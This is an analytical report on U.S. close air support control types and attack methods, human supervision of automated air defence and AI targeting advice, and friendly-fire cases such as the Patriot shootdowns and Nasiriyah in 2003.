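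Habit makes the problem worse. Brady, who flew close air support for a decade, found that planned missions were rare and that controllers and crews tended to go through the whole nine-line brief over the radio even when planners had worked out the strike in detail. Forces also tend to treat every air strike on the near side of the fire support coordination line as close air support, although doctrine does not require this. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq the Army often drew that line more than 100 kilometres from its troops, and in recent exercises it has been 30 to 40 kilometres away, so much of the ground behind it holds no friendly soldiers.

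Brady would keep clearance, but suggests that ground commanders could approve nine-line briefs in advance and use Type 3, or set up engagement areas with restrictions attached. They could also adopt the Marine Corps' Battlefield Coordination Line, which marks where the danger to friendly troops is low enough for crews to use interdiction procedures. If a target appeared outside the agreed areas, or the ground situation changed, controllers would go back to clearing each attack. The main earlier treatment Brady cites is RAND's 2005 study *Beyond Close Air Support*, which also covers how controllers should carry out terminal attack control.

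The best reason for the controllers' caution is that a target far from friendly troops may still be close to civilians. The Joint Chiefs warn that excessive civilian harm can reduce public support for a war and bring stricter rules of engagement. A column of vehicles on a road may contain civilians, or other traffic may catch up with it between the first bomb and the third. If each attack needs its own clearance, a controller who learns of this in time can withhold the next bomb. Brady also accepts that the ground commander must approve a strike because it can affect later plans, for example by wrecking a bridge the troops will need.

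The per-attack clearances probably added little delay in Brady's example. At 30-second intervals, four bombs would take 90 seconds from the first release to the last, with or without a "cleared hot" for each. Any serious delay would have come earlier, while the crew waited for distant staff to approve the target. Type 3 would not remove that wait, because the supported unit's battle staff must approve Type 3 targeting data too. Brady calls Type 3 reactive in its present form. The proposal to approve areas and targets before the aircraft arrive is therefore stronger than the complaint about the number of clearances, at least where commanders have good reason to think civilians are absent.

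### How often controllers use and practise each type

Public combat figures give only a rough idea of how often controllers use each type. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Armed Overwatch* reports that aircraft struck 15,592 aim points on missions labelled kill-box interdiction or close air support during the month of major combat in Iraq in 2003. A kill box is a block of the battlefield in which aircraft may attack with little further coordination. These missions made up 79 percent of the air attack effort, and the magazine describes much of it as "Type III", with controllers clearing aircraft to bomb in a certain area for a set time. Type 3 was evidently common in its early months, but its share can't be calculated because the total also includes interdiction.

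Figures from Afghanistan are even less helpful. The Air Force chief of staff, General Mark Welsh, put the average at 20,000 close air support sorties a year. Benitez (2016), in *How Afghanistan Distorted Close Air Support and Why it Matters*, questioned whether they were really close air support. Even if they all were, the figure would not give the number of attacks, because a sortie is one flight by one aircraft, which may attack several times or not at all.

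The U.S. Air Force's training requirements are more precise. They set minimum numbers of controls, which are attacks that the trainee or controller directs. Live controls use a real weapon, dry controls use a real aircraft that releases nothing, and the rest take place in a simulator.

| Control | Minimum for certification | Minimum every six months afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 2, live or dry | 1, simulator allowed, but no more than 12 months between live or dry controls |
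| Type 2 | 2, simulator allowed | 1, simulator allowed |
| Type 3 | 1, simulator allowed | 1, simulator allowed |
| Any type, with a live weapon | 2 | 1 |

A controller can thus qualify and stay qualified without ever clearing a real aircraft under Type 3. The stricter rule for Type 1 makes sense because controllers must learn to find a distant aircraft and judge its path by eye. The Air Force does not count Type 1 practice with hired aircraft that fall short of its performance standards. Type 3 depends more on briefing, setting limits and following an engagement by radio, which a simulator can reproduce fairly well. But one control every six months is very little practice at deciding when to let a crew make several attacks on one clearance.

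Controllers must keep a log of every control since their certification, including simulated ones, and on deployment they must record combat and other missions. These logs might show how often controllers use each type in war. But they are individual records, and for security reasons the Air Force limits what controllers may enter in them on deployment.

A controller who misses one of the controls required every six months is no longer current and must make it up under a qualified colleague's supervision. After 24 months the controller must complete the whole list again with an instructor. Controllers must be current when they deploy, and the Air Force then treats them as current until they return. A controller who used only Type 2 during a year-long deployment would therefore stay current in Types 1 and 3 until returning, and would then have to catch up on both.

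## What the type number leaves out: sight, aim and risk

Someone who has just learned the three types will probably rank them by how closely people control the attack, from Type 1 as the closest to Type 3 as the least close. The U.S. Marine Corps training handout *Aviation Employment Considerations*, which keeps the 2003 wording, likewise calls Type 1 the "most restrictive" form of control and Type 3 the "least restrictive".

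The controller's minimum duties generally decrease from Type 1 to Type 3, except that Type 3 always requires the battle staff to approve the targeting data and Type 2 only sometimes does. But the controller is only one of the people who might notice that a target is wrong. The type of control does not determine what the aircrew must see, who chooses the point the weapon flies to, or where the target information comes from.

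### Method of attack

The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat the method of attack as an agreement among the supported commander, the controller and the crew about what the crew must find before they release a weapon. In a bomb-on-target attack, the crew must find either the target, by eye or with a sensor, or a mark from which the controller can direct them. In a bomb-on-coordinate attack, they release on the coordinates in the nine-line brief and do not need to find the target.

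An attack can count as "bomb on target" even if the pilots never see the soldiers they are attacking. In one of the Joint Chiefs' sample missions, for example, against a dug-in platoon, the pilots report only that they see the burst of a marking shell, and the controller tells them to aim 100 metres south of it.

The weapon does not determine the method either. Most attacks with satellite-guided bombs are bomb on coordinate, but so are attacks with unguided bombs dropped from above cloud, and attacks with laser-guided bombs when somebody outside the attacking flight points the laser. If the crew point the laser themselves, the attack is bomb on target.

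The choice between bomb on target and bomb on coordinate changes where the controller should spend time. For bomb on target, the coordinates need only bring the crew's eyes or sensor to the right area and let the staff approve the attack. For bomb on coordinate, the coordinates have to be accurate enough to produce the desired effect by themselves. The crew of every aircraft that will release must therefore read back the target's elevation and location from the aircraft's own weapon or navigation system, and may not alter the figures afterwards. For bomb on target, only the lead crew has to read them back unless the controller asks for more.

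The Joint Chiefs call type and method "separate and independent", and allow any type with either method. The U.S. Marine Corps repeats that rule in its handout, but a page earlier it allows a Type 1 controller to say "cleared hot" only once the crew have seen the target or its mark, which would rule out Type 1 with bomb on coordinate. The handout also gives a crew's inability to see the target as a reason for using Type 2. Neither condition is in the 2014 joint manual. The ladder is probably left over from a time when the type number did indicate something about what the crew could see.

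### Six combinations

The three types and two methods make six combinations, and the Joint Chiefs include a sample mission for each. The table gives the minimum requirements. Here, aiming means choosing the exact point the weapon should hit.

| Type and method | Who must see the target | Who aims | Who decides when to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, bomb on target | Controller; crew must see it or a mark | Crew, with the controller's corrections | Controller permits each run, crew choose the moment |
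| Type 1, bomb on coordinate | Controller | Controller, by giving the coordinates | Same |
| Type 2, bomb on target | Controller or another source; crew must see it or a mark | Crew, with the controller's corrections | Same |
| Type 2, bomb on coordinate | Controller or another source | Controller, by giving the coordinates | Same |
| Type 3, bomb on target | Controller or another source; crew must see it or a mark | Crew, who may also choose among several targets | Crew, within the limits |
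| Type 3, bomb on coordinate | Controller or another source | Controller sets the point or line, crew may spread bombs along it | Crew, within the limits |

If somebody outside the flight guides the bomb with a laser, that person does the final aiming.

In one sample mission, the controller changes the method of attack halfway through without changing the type of control. A machine gun in a concealed hole has pinned down a reconnaissance team, and the only aircraft available is a single F-16 flown by a junior pilot. The gun is 800 metres away in a nearly featureless field of tall grass. The controller doubts that any description would lead the pilot to it, but can work out a grid reference, and so briefs Type 1, bomb on coordinate. The pilot drops two unguided bombs on the reference while the controller watches the aircraft. The bombs land about 25 metres west of the gun. The pilot can now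 use the impacts as a reference point, so the controller changes to bomb on target and tells the pilot to aim 25 metres east of them. The controller does the same work on both runs, but the pilot, who did not need to see anything on the first, must see the bomb craters or smoke on the second.

Two other missions are harder to fit on a ladder. In the first, the cloud base is 500 feet above the ground and the controller can see a company of infantry in a trench. Two F/A-18s carry satellite-guided bombs, and the controller briefs Type 2, bomb on coordinate. The crews enter the coordinates and check that the point is where they would expect the enemy to be. On the run, they report a heading of 300 degrees. The controller checks that this is within the permitted 280 to 320 degrees and says "cleared hot" to the flight. The crews drop their bombs through the cloud without ever seeing the trench.

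In the other mission, the controller uses Type 3, bomb on target, against a mechanized company in a field. A reconnaissance team uses a laser to guide the sensors of two A-10s onto the vehicles, then asks the pilots what they see. The pilots count five vehicles, two facing south and three in a line facing east, and the team confirms that these are the target. The controller waits for this confirmation before clearing the pilots to engage for ten minutes. The pilots decide which vehicle to attack and when, and they can look at each one before firing.

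By type number, the F/A-18 attack is under more control, because the controller clears that particular pass. Yet the A-10 pilots can notice that a vehicle is an ambulance. The F/A-18 pilots cannot see the trench, and although the controller makes up for this by seeing it, they could not catch a controller's mistake by looking. A controller may even ask for Type 3 because the pilots have come to know more. For example, an airborne controller may clear the first weapon under Type 1 or 2, wait until every aircraft in the flight has the target in view, and then ask to go to Type 3 for the rest.

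In the Type 2 bomb-on-target mission, the controller cannot see the target, two armoured personnel carriers that a scout has found. The controller asks the crew to describe what their sensor shows, and they report a large intersection with an L-shaped building on one corner. The controller asks which way the short leg of the L points. They answer east, then find two vehicles beside the building. The controller assigns one to each aircraft and clears each attack separately, relying on the conversation about the building to check that the crews are looking at the right target.

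A Type 3 bomb-on-coordinate attack may give the crew the most discretion and the least sight of the target. In the Joint Chiefs' example, a B-52 bombs a jungle tree line for 30 minutes while a company 1,700 metres to the southeast waits to assault across a river. The controller gives grid references for the two ends of a line about 640 metres long. The crew choose the bombs and the intervals between them without having to see any enemy soldiers. The controller also limits the attack headings to between 20 and 70 degrees. The line runs at about 51 degrees, so bombs that fall long or short should land along the river instead of towards the company.

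### Why watching the aircraft does not control a satellite-guided bomb

Cloud prevented the controller at the trench from using Type 1 control, but the Joint Chiefs advise against using Type 1 with satellite-guided bombs even in clear weather.

The effect of a heading error shows why. An unguided bomb released in level flight from 20,000 feet at 450 knots would, ignoring air resistance, fall for about 35 seconds and travel about 8 kilometres forward. If the pilot's heading were wrong by ten degrees, the bomb would land about 1.4 kilometres to one side. A trained observer has a reasonable chance of seeing a ten-degree error and refusing clearance. A satellite-guided bomb released with the same error would steer back towards its coordinates if they were within reach, so the error would hardly matter.

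By contrast, a controller watching the aircraft would probably not notice an error in the coordinates. The trench had the grid reference 234 876, and the nearest friendly troops were 1,100 metres to its south. If a crew entered 866 for the second number, the aim point would move 1,000 metres south, to about 100 metres from those troops. The pilot could still report a heading of 300 degrees. A readback taken from the weapon would expose the error, because the controller would hear the figure the bomb would use.

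In its 2020 doctrine, the U.S. Air Force calls verifying the target before the attack the most important way to reduce risk. For guided weapons, it suggests that checking the point chosen with the aircraft's sensor, or the coordinates entered in the weapon, may be more useful than checking the direction of the aircraft's nose. Type 1 control requires the controller to see the target with the naked eye or through optics such as binoculars, so watching live video from the aircraft's targeting camera on a laptop does not count. Yet the Air Force thinks a controller watching that video may be better able to keep the attack away from friendly troops than one looking up at a high-flying aircraft.

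Watching still has some use, because guidance can fail. A bomb that does not steer will fall roughly where an unguided one would, and the Joint Chiefs list attack directions poorly planned for such failures among the major causes of collateral damage. The heading limits at the trench guard against that accident, but not against a bomb that flies accurately to the wrong place.

The Joint Chiefs' advice concerns weapons guided by satellite or inertial navigation, and it does not rule out bomb-on-coordinate attacks under Type 1 control. The pilot who attacked the machine gun used unguided bombs, whose path the controller could judge.

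### When the crew supply the evidence

When the observer is the crew asking for clearance, the crew's mistake can survive both readback and correlation.

In Brady's example, the crew found the column of vehicles themselves. Suppose they had mistaken a civilian convoy for fighters, and the distant staff who approved the strike had no other view of it. The crew would report the coordinates of an enemy column, the controller would put them in the nine-line brief, and the crew would read them back correctly. Correlation would also succeed, because both sides would mean the same vehicles. The controller could still stop the attack at each separate clearance, but would have no new reason to do so.

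The Joint Chiefs' check on single-source data is approval by the commander's battle staff, which fixes only part of this weakness. The staff may know that a friendly patrol has moved onto that road, or may be able to send another aircraft to look. They can often catch a threat to friendly troops by comparing the position with their map. They cannot see from the map whether the men in the trucks are armed, so without a second view of the target their approval protects civilians less well. A video feed from the attacking aircraft would help, since the controller could judge the pictures instead of the crew's description.

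Crew-supplied coordinates are acceptable when somebody else can check them. In another sample mission, a patrol comes under fire from a pickup truck in an alley. The controller gives the target's location as 200 metres east of a road intersection, without a grid reference. The crew use their own sensor to work out a rough grid and read it back, and the controller compares it with where the truck should be. The controller has independent evidence because the truck is shooting at the patrol.

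The separation can disappear almost entirely when the attacker is also an airborne controller. If the ground controller has agreed beforehand, this crew may find a target, aim at it and release under their own control. They must still call "in" before release, which lets the ground controller stop them, and the supported unit must approve the attack. "Per-attack clearance" can therefore refer to a decision made in the attacking aircraft.

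### Three things that resemble a type of control

Terminal guidance does not give permission to attack. In the A-10 mission, the reconnaissance team handles the laser guidance and the controller gives the clearance by saying "cleared to engage". Guidance and clearance are easier to confuse when one person does both. In another mission, a controller in a helicopter clears an F-16 under Type 2, the pilot releases the bomb on coordinates, and the controller then guides it with the helicopter's laser. The U.S. Air Force warns against confusing Type 3 with terminal guidance or interdiction.

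Weapons control status is an air defence measure. Under "weapons free", a missile crew may fire at any aircraft not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at aircraft identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. The U.S. Air Force lists weapons control status, warning conditions and fire control orders as the three tools the area air defence commander uses to manage the battle. Commanders can delegate authority over the status to the tactical level.

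Weapons free is a much looser permission than a Type 3 clearance, although the word "free" suggests the two are similar. A Type 3 clearance goes to a particular crew for one engagement, after correlation on a target. Weapons free is a standing condition with no named target, and a crew may fire on an aircraft because they have failed to identify it. Under Type 3, a pilot who cannot tell whether a truck belongs to the target set may not attack it.

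Rules of engagement are senior commanders' orders setting the circumstances in which their forces may use weapons. They apply under every type of control, even after the controller says "cleared hot." They can also require a controller for attacks far enough from friendly troops not to need one otherwise. According to the U.S. Air Force, the rules in stability operations often require the ground commander to clear all fires in the area, which in practice limits aircraft to close air support procedures. This might explain some of the close control that Brady blames on habit. A controller working under such a rule could choose Type 3 over Type 2, but could not let the crew attack as if on an interdiction mission.

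### What "degree of control" can mean

"Closer control" of an attack can mean several things, and the type number ranks attacks by only some of them.

| Sense of "control" | What settles it | How the types compare |
|---|---|---|
| How often the controller must give permission | Type of control | Types 1 and 2 equal, Type 3 lower |
| What the controller must see | Type of control | Type 1 higher, Types 2 and 3 equal |
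| What the crew must see | Method of attack | No difference |
| Who chooses the next target in a group | Type of control and the stated limits | Usually the controller under Types 1 and 2; the crew may under Type 3 |
| Who aims | Method of attack, and who holds any laser | No difference |
| How well people can predict where the weapon will land | Weapon and quality of the target data | Type 1 helps mainly with unguided weapons |
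| Whether the evidence is independent of the crew | Source of the target data | Type 1 ensures it, Types 2 and 3 do not |

The trench attack scores higher than the A-10 attack on permission but lower on what the crew can see. Neither score can simply replace the other, because a controller who clears a run and a pilot who looks at the vehicle catch different mistakes. For the same reason, the type number does not fix the level of risk. A commander with poor coordinates and a pilot who can see the enemy may need a bomb-on-target attack more than any particular type of control. If a machine replaced the crew, their work would pass to software or to a supervisor, and that work appears mostly in the rows that the type number does not settle.

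## Monitoring and aborting after clearance is given

Once a controller has cleared an attack, the main control left is the abort, which is available under all three types. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the controller to use it if friendly troops seem to be in danger, if the aircraft is heading for the wrong target, or if the crew's safety depends on it. After an aircraft calls "in", everyone on the frequency should stay silent until the controller has cleared or aborted the run, but anyone who thinks an abort is necessary should call one.

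The crew also have to know that an abort order is genuine. When they check in, the flight leader can give the controller a short challenge code, such as "Bravo Romeo Tango". The controller looks up the correct reply, such as the letter D, but does not transmit it unless the attack has to be stopped, and then calls "abort Delta" three times. If they have not agreed on a code, the controller only needs to say "abort" three times.

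Under Types 1 and 2, the controller can abort an attack only until release, which usually comes seconds after "cleared hot". If the controller gives clearance ten seconds before release and a family walks out of a house two seconds later, eight seconds remain for the controller to notice them, decide and speak, and for the pilot to hold the weapon. That is possible but tight, so the controller's main power under these types is to refuse clearance.

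Type 3 leaves much more time to abort, because an abort takes far less than the two or three minutes between the Harriers' runs in the river example. However, the controller is more likely to lack information. The Joint Chiefs expect controllers to watch for civilians entering the area, but the crew need not report between attacks, and a controller who can see neither the aircraft nor the target learns very little while the radio is silent. Smoke and dust can also hide the result of an attack for several minutes, and the crew may attack again before the air clears.

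If the radio fails before "cleared hot", a Type 1 or Type 2 attack stops because the crew have no permission to release weapons. If it fails after "cleared to engage" in a Type 3 attack, the crew still have permission and the controller can't withdraw it. The attack then continues until the crew stop or the time window closes, which is a good reason to keep the window short.

### Diverting a weapon already in the air

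In 2014 the Joint Chiefs added guidance on post-launch abort, in which the crew steer a guided weapon away from its target after release. Few weapons allow this. The Joint Chiefs give the Hellfire missile as a suitable example and advise against trying it with Paveway II laser-guided bombs or the GBU-54, a bomb with both satellite and laser guidance.

The supported commander must approve the post-launch abort plan before the attack, including the point where the diverted weapon will land and the ground between that point and the target. The controller passes the point to the crew as a restriction and explains when to use it, and the crew read the instructions back. The crew may not divert the weapon unless the controller then says "post launch abort approved as briefed". To order the abort, the controller gives the aircraft's call sign and says "abort".

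The Joint Chiefs call diverting a weapon in flight a last resort because weapons in close air support typically fly for less than 30 seconds. They also tell controllers not to present it to decision makers as a way of reducing collateral damage. A diverted weapon still explodes, and it may do more harm at the new location.

A rough time budget shows the difficulty. Assume that a weapon takes 25 seconds to reach its target, the controller is watching the target, and the crew have an approved diversion point. If a truck drives into view, the controller takes four seconds to notice it and recognise the danger, four to decide and three to make the call. The crew take another four to hear the call and redirect the weapon. These illustrative and fairly generous figures add up to 15 seconds.

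| When the truck comes into view | Steering time left | Farthest the weapon could shift |
|---|---|---|
| At release | 10 seconds | About 490 metres |
| 5 seconds after release | 5 seconds | About 120 metres |
| 8 seconds after release | 2 seconds | About 20 metres |
| 10 seconds after release or later | None | None |

The distances assume that the weapon can immediately accelerate sideways as hard as gravity pulls it down. The distance grows with the square of the steering time, so halving the time cuts the distance to a quarter. During the last 15 seconds of the fall, the controller cannot change where the weapon lands, whatever they notice.

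A truck travelling at 36 kilometres an hour covers 150 metres in those 15 seconds. If it will reach the target just as the weapon does, the controller has to recognise the danger while the truck is still more than 150 metres away, when it may look like ordinary traffic. Some proposed rules for autonomous weapons require that people be able to intervene and deactivate them, but a supervisor would face the same problem with a munition in its final dive.

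### A reason to doubt

Hours of warning don't lead to an abort if the people who could call it never learn of a reason to. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that studies military operations, describes an attack in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010. The crew of a Predator drone watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours while an American special forces team waited on the ground. Analysts studying the drone's video told its crew that there were children in the vehicles, but the team never learned of that report. By the time helicopters attacked, the vehicles were about 12 kilometres from the team.

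The helicopters fired missiles and then rockets. The pilots saw people running from the vehicles in brightly coloured clothes of the kind Afghan women wear, stopped firing and reported that they might have hit civilians. There were 23 civilian casualties. The ground team had time and a working chain of communication, but had misidentified the target. The crews stopped the attack because they could see the people they were shooting at.

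An abort also stops an attack only while the doubt that prompted it remains. At Nasiriyah in 2003, American aircraft received a new clearance after an abort and continued attacking Marines.

CNA therefore argues for doing more of the work earlier. From 2009, commanders in Afghanistan put more effort into learning what normal civilian activity looked like in an area, and planned alternatives such as placing snipers beforehand so that troops would need air strikes less often. The international force caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent harm to its missions or its own safety. It changed several things at once, so the figures cannot be used to work out how much each one helped. But the earlier learning and planning plausibly contributed, because they left soldiers with fewer judgements to make under pressure.

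### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Some of the best-documented evidence on people supervising automated weapons comes from the Patriot, an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Hawley's (2007) Army Research Laboratory report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, the system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

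In CNA's account, the F/A-18 was returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad, and an American early warning aircraft was reporting it as friendly. The Patriot system tracked it separately as unknown and did not connect the two tracks. When the software classified it as a ballistic missile heading for the area the battery was defending, the operator ordered the firing units into operate mode without examining the track. The system fired automatically a few seconds later, with no pilot or gunner between the operator's permission and the launch.

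The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, found that the Patriot system ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That would suit a missile attack too heavy for people to keep up with. In Iraq, however, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, or more than 4,000 for each missile.

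A system with this record can look reliable and still be dangerous. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, and not every flight passed near a battery. But American Patriot units made only 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. An operator could watch the screen for weeks without seeing a serious error, then face a target that had nearly a one in five chance of being friendly. Watching routine traffic taught operators very little about how far to trust the software at the moment of firing.

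Hawley traces the operators' trust to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not include this information. Crews practised fixed drills more than judgement, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key posts. As engineers automated more of the system, the crew's job changed from operating it to supervising it, but their training and procedures did not change accordingly. Hawley's account is based on investigation reports, interviews and observation, and two incidents cannot show how often a better-trained crew would have caught such an error.

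Operators also had little independent information to challenge the software with. The Defense Science Board found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, and that weak links to other radars could leave a battery "very much alone". The Board recommended more operator control along with better identification and communication. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) likewise looks beyond the operators to how armed forces buy systems and develop their software.

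More suspicion alone would not have solved the problem, because an operator needs some way to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

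Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, argues that automation has turned air defence operators into passive supervisors who may have nothing useful to do for long periods and then only a couple of seconds to decide. Bode draws on the two Patriot cases and the shooting down of three airliners, including the one hit by the Vincennes. All five cases are failures, so they show how supervision breaks down but not how often it works.

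It would be unwise to count the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 as newer evidence about automated weapons. The Associated Press report *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. But AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* points to a Kuwaiti fighter aircraft, in which case a pilot probably fired the missiles.

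### Experiments with machine advice

Software now also recommends targets for people to approve. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that the U.S. military used one such system, Maven, in the 2026 war with Iran to give commanders information in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. Their experiment tested whether people notice when the advice is wrong.

The participants were 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, tested in May 2025, and 702 students and graduates aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. They had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the wings and tail of a pictured aircraft whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

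Kahn and colleagues looked at AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0 percent. Those percentages seem to include rounds with correct advice, about half of the total. A separate analysis of only the rounds with wrong advice found rates of 8.3 and 18.2 percent. These figures are more useful for a supervisor of weapons, and they mean that even the cadets accepted about one bad recommendation in twelve.

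The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which probably overstates their distrust. It counted participants as rejecting advice whenever they did not switch answers, and judging by the number of rounds, the total seems to include people whose first answer was already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

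The cadets' better results are encouraging, but training may not be the cause. The cadets differed from the civilians in other ways, and in the practice rounds they identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, background in AI, age and sex. The experiment doesn't show the effect of time pressure, because the comparison leaves out the harder rounds.

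The task was also easier in one respect than supervising a Patriot battery, because participants had to decide for themselves before they saw the advice and so had something to compare it with. The experiment could not test errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine has raised no alarm. A controller monitoring a Type 3 engagement, or a person watching an autonomous weapon, is exposed to that error, since the attack continues unless they intervene.

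Laboratory participants also see far more errors than operators do. In *What is Human in Judgment?* about half of the advice was wrong. In the medical experiment in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), each participant worked through 12 emergency cases. Six came with AI recommendations on both blood transfusion and neurosurgery, and three of these 12 recommendations were deliberately wrong. People who see errors this often have good reason to keep checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people wrongly trusted automation more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The experiments may therefore underestimate how often a supervisor would miss a rare mistake, and better software could make the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

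Supervising several systems adds to the workload. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) describes experiments on how many decisions automation should refer to a person. The researchers measured how accurately people classified objects when given 6, 9, 12 or 15 of them. In the first experiment, they discarded the data of ten of the 28 participants, who had completed less than 55 percent of the tasks. That may be sensible for estimating accuracy, but it removes people who could not keep up, and a commander would want to know about them when deciding how many weapons to give one supervisor.

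A supervisor of several systems must also work out which one went wrong. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) examines this problem with a game in which separate AIs advise on defence and offence. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how far they trusted each AI and whether they had wanted to control which targets the aircraft engaged. Delay matters for weapons too, because smoke may hide a bad hit while the same software chooses its next target.

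The time budget for a single weapon becomes harder to meet as one person supervises more of them. A person who supervises six munitions and checks each in turn for five seconds looks at each one every 30 seconds. A munition with a 25-second flight could start its attack and hit its target in that interval.

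## Friendly-fire strikes and the type of control in use

The investigations of two American friendly-fire strikes were detailed enough to show how much the type of control mattered. At Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, a controller used Type 3, and two aircraft attacked a company of U.S. Marines. In southern Afghanistan in 2014, a controller cleared a bomber for a single pass, as under Type 2, and its bombs killed five American soldiers and one Afghan. Both times the controller and the aircrew agreed on the target but were wrong about who was there.

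### The canal at Nasiriyah

On 23 March 2003 a Marine battalion set out to capture two bridges on the eastern side of Nasiriyah, a city of about 560,000 people, so that other Marine forces could advance north towards Baghdad. One crossed the Euphrates in the south and the other the Saddam Canal in the north. Planners called the four kilometres of road between them Ambush Alley, according to *An-Nasiriyah*, Marine Corps University's history of the battle.

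The battalion commander planned to keep most of the force off that road. Company B, which had the tanks, would cross the southern bridge, turn right and go around the edge of the city. Company A would hold the southern bridge. Company C would follow Company B and capture the canal bridge while Company B covered it with fire.

The plan broke down soon after Company B crossed the Euphrates. Its vehicles drove onto ground that looked firm and sank into silt and sewage. Tall buildings, power lines and crowded frequencies cut off most radio traffic. When the commander of Company C crossed the Euphrates bridge, he could not see Company B or hear the battalion commander. He concluded that Company B had gone straight ahead, and took his own company up Ambush Alley under heavy fire and over the canal. At about 13:00 he briefly reached the battalion commander by radio and reported that he had the canal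 bridge, but nobody in Company B heard him.

The Marines farthest forward were now north of the canal, and the officer directing the aircraft did not know it. Each battalion had two controllers for its three companies, plus an air officer at its headquarters. Company C, the last in the column, had no controller. Company B's controller could talk to aircraft easily but could barely reach anyone on the ground outside his company. The air officer's radios were barely working, but in one brief contact he told the controller to get any air support he could. The controller called for help on the emergency frequency, and two A-10s, single-seat ground-attack aircraft, answered.

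The pilots spotted vehicles north of the canal and passed their positions to the controller. He asked Company B's commander whether his company was still in the lead, and the commander said it was. The controller could see neither the aircraft nor the vehicles, but he and the pilots could all see smoke from a burning vehicle on the road beyond the bridge, so they used it as a reference point. The burning vehicle was one of Company C's armoured vehicles, which an Iraqi rocket had hit. Correlation established that both sides meant the same place, but not whose vehicle was burning.

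The controller then cleared the A-10s to attack anything north of the canal. This limit had the same form as the one in the earlier river example and was easy for the pilots to apply from the air, but it protected the Marines only if none of them had crossed. The controller told the pilots that no friendly troops were north of the canal, according to an Air Force report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Report Details ‘Friendly Fire’ Casualties in Deadly Battle*.

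The battalion's orders did not allow Type 3 control without the battalion commander's approval. The controller did not ask for it because he believed reaching the commander would take a very long time, if he could do it at all, and the A-10s would not wait indefinitely. Company B was under heavy fire, and he later said, "I felt that if I did not act, Marines would die."

### Fifteen minutes of attacks

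The attacks on Company C lasted about 15 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times. The A-10s first dropped three bombs, which the Marines apparently mistook for Iraqi mortar shells. The pilots then fired their 30-millimetre guns. A lieutenant who had come under A-10 fire in the 1991 Gulf War recognised the sound at once. Another officer fired two red flares, the signal to cease fire, but the pilots made several more runs.

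Four of Company C's vehicles, carrying dead and wounded Marines, then drove south across the canal. The pilots took them for part of an enemy column and reported them to the controller. Intelligence officers had warned of Iraqi armour heading south, so he approved an attack on these vehicles too, although they had left the area he had first cleared for attack. Each A-10 destroyed one vehicle with a missile.

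At one point the controller thought he saw Humvees, light American military vehicles, ahead of Company B. He told the pilots to abort and checked again whether Company B was in front. Its commander, who had no newer information than the controller, said it was, and the controller cleared the A-10s to continue.

The attacks ended because the lieutenant who had recognised the guns eventually found a radio with a long antenna and reached the battalion's fire support coordinator. Battalion headquarters could not contact the controller but seems to have reached the regiment, and word somehow got to the controller. He called an abort, and the A-10s stopped within a few minutes of the lieutenant's report.

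Company C lost 18 Marines that day. Investigators from Central Command, the U.S. military headquarters for the Middle East, attributed eight of the deaths to enemy fire but could not establish whether the Iraqis or the A-10s had killed the other ten. Nine men died when one vehicle exploded, and the wreckage showed that both Iraqi rockets and American aircraft had hit it. The board had at first blamed friendly fire for more of the casualties, then revised its findings. At least eight Marines testified that they saw others hit at the moment of an A-10 attack, so the aircraft very likely killed at least one Marine. One father told the newspaper that the officers who briefed him said somebody had accidentally recorded over the film from the aircraft's gun cameras.

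The figures for the wounded are also inconsistent. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) lists 17 wounded, with only one conclusively hit by friendly fire and three more in vehicles that took fire from both sides. Marine Corps University quotes a later part of the investigation, in which the board attributed 15 of the 17 to a combination of friendly and enemy fire.

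### What the investigators blamed

The board found that the direct cause was the controller's breach of the order on Type 3. If he had reached the battalion commander, he would have learned that Marines were north of the canal. If he had failed to reach him but obeyed the order, the A-10s would not have attacked. The board also accepted that the controller had acted to save lives and praised his conduct over the following days.

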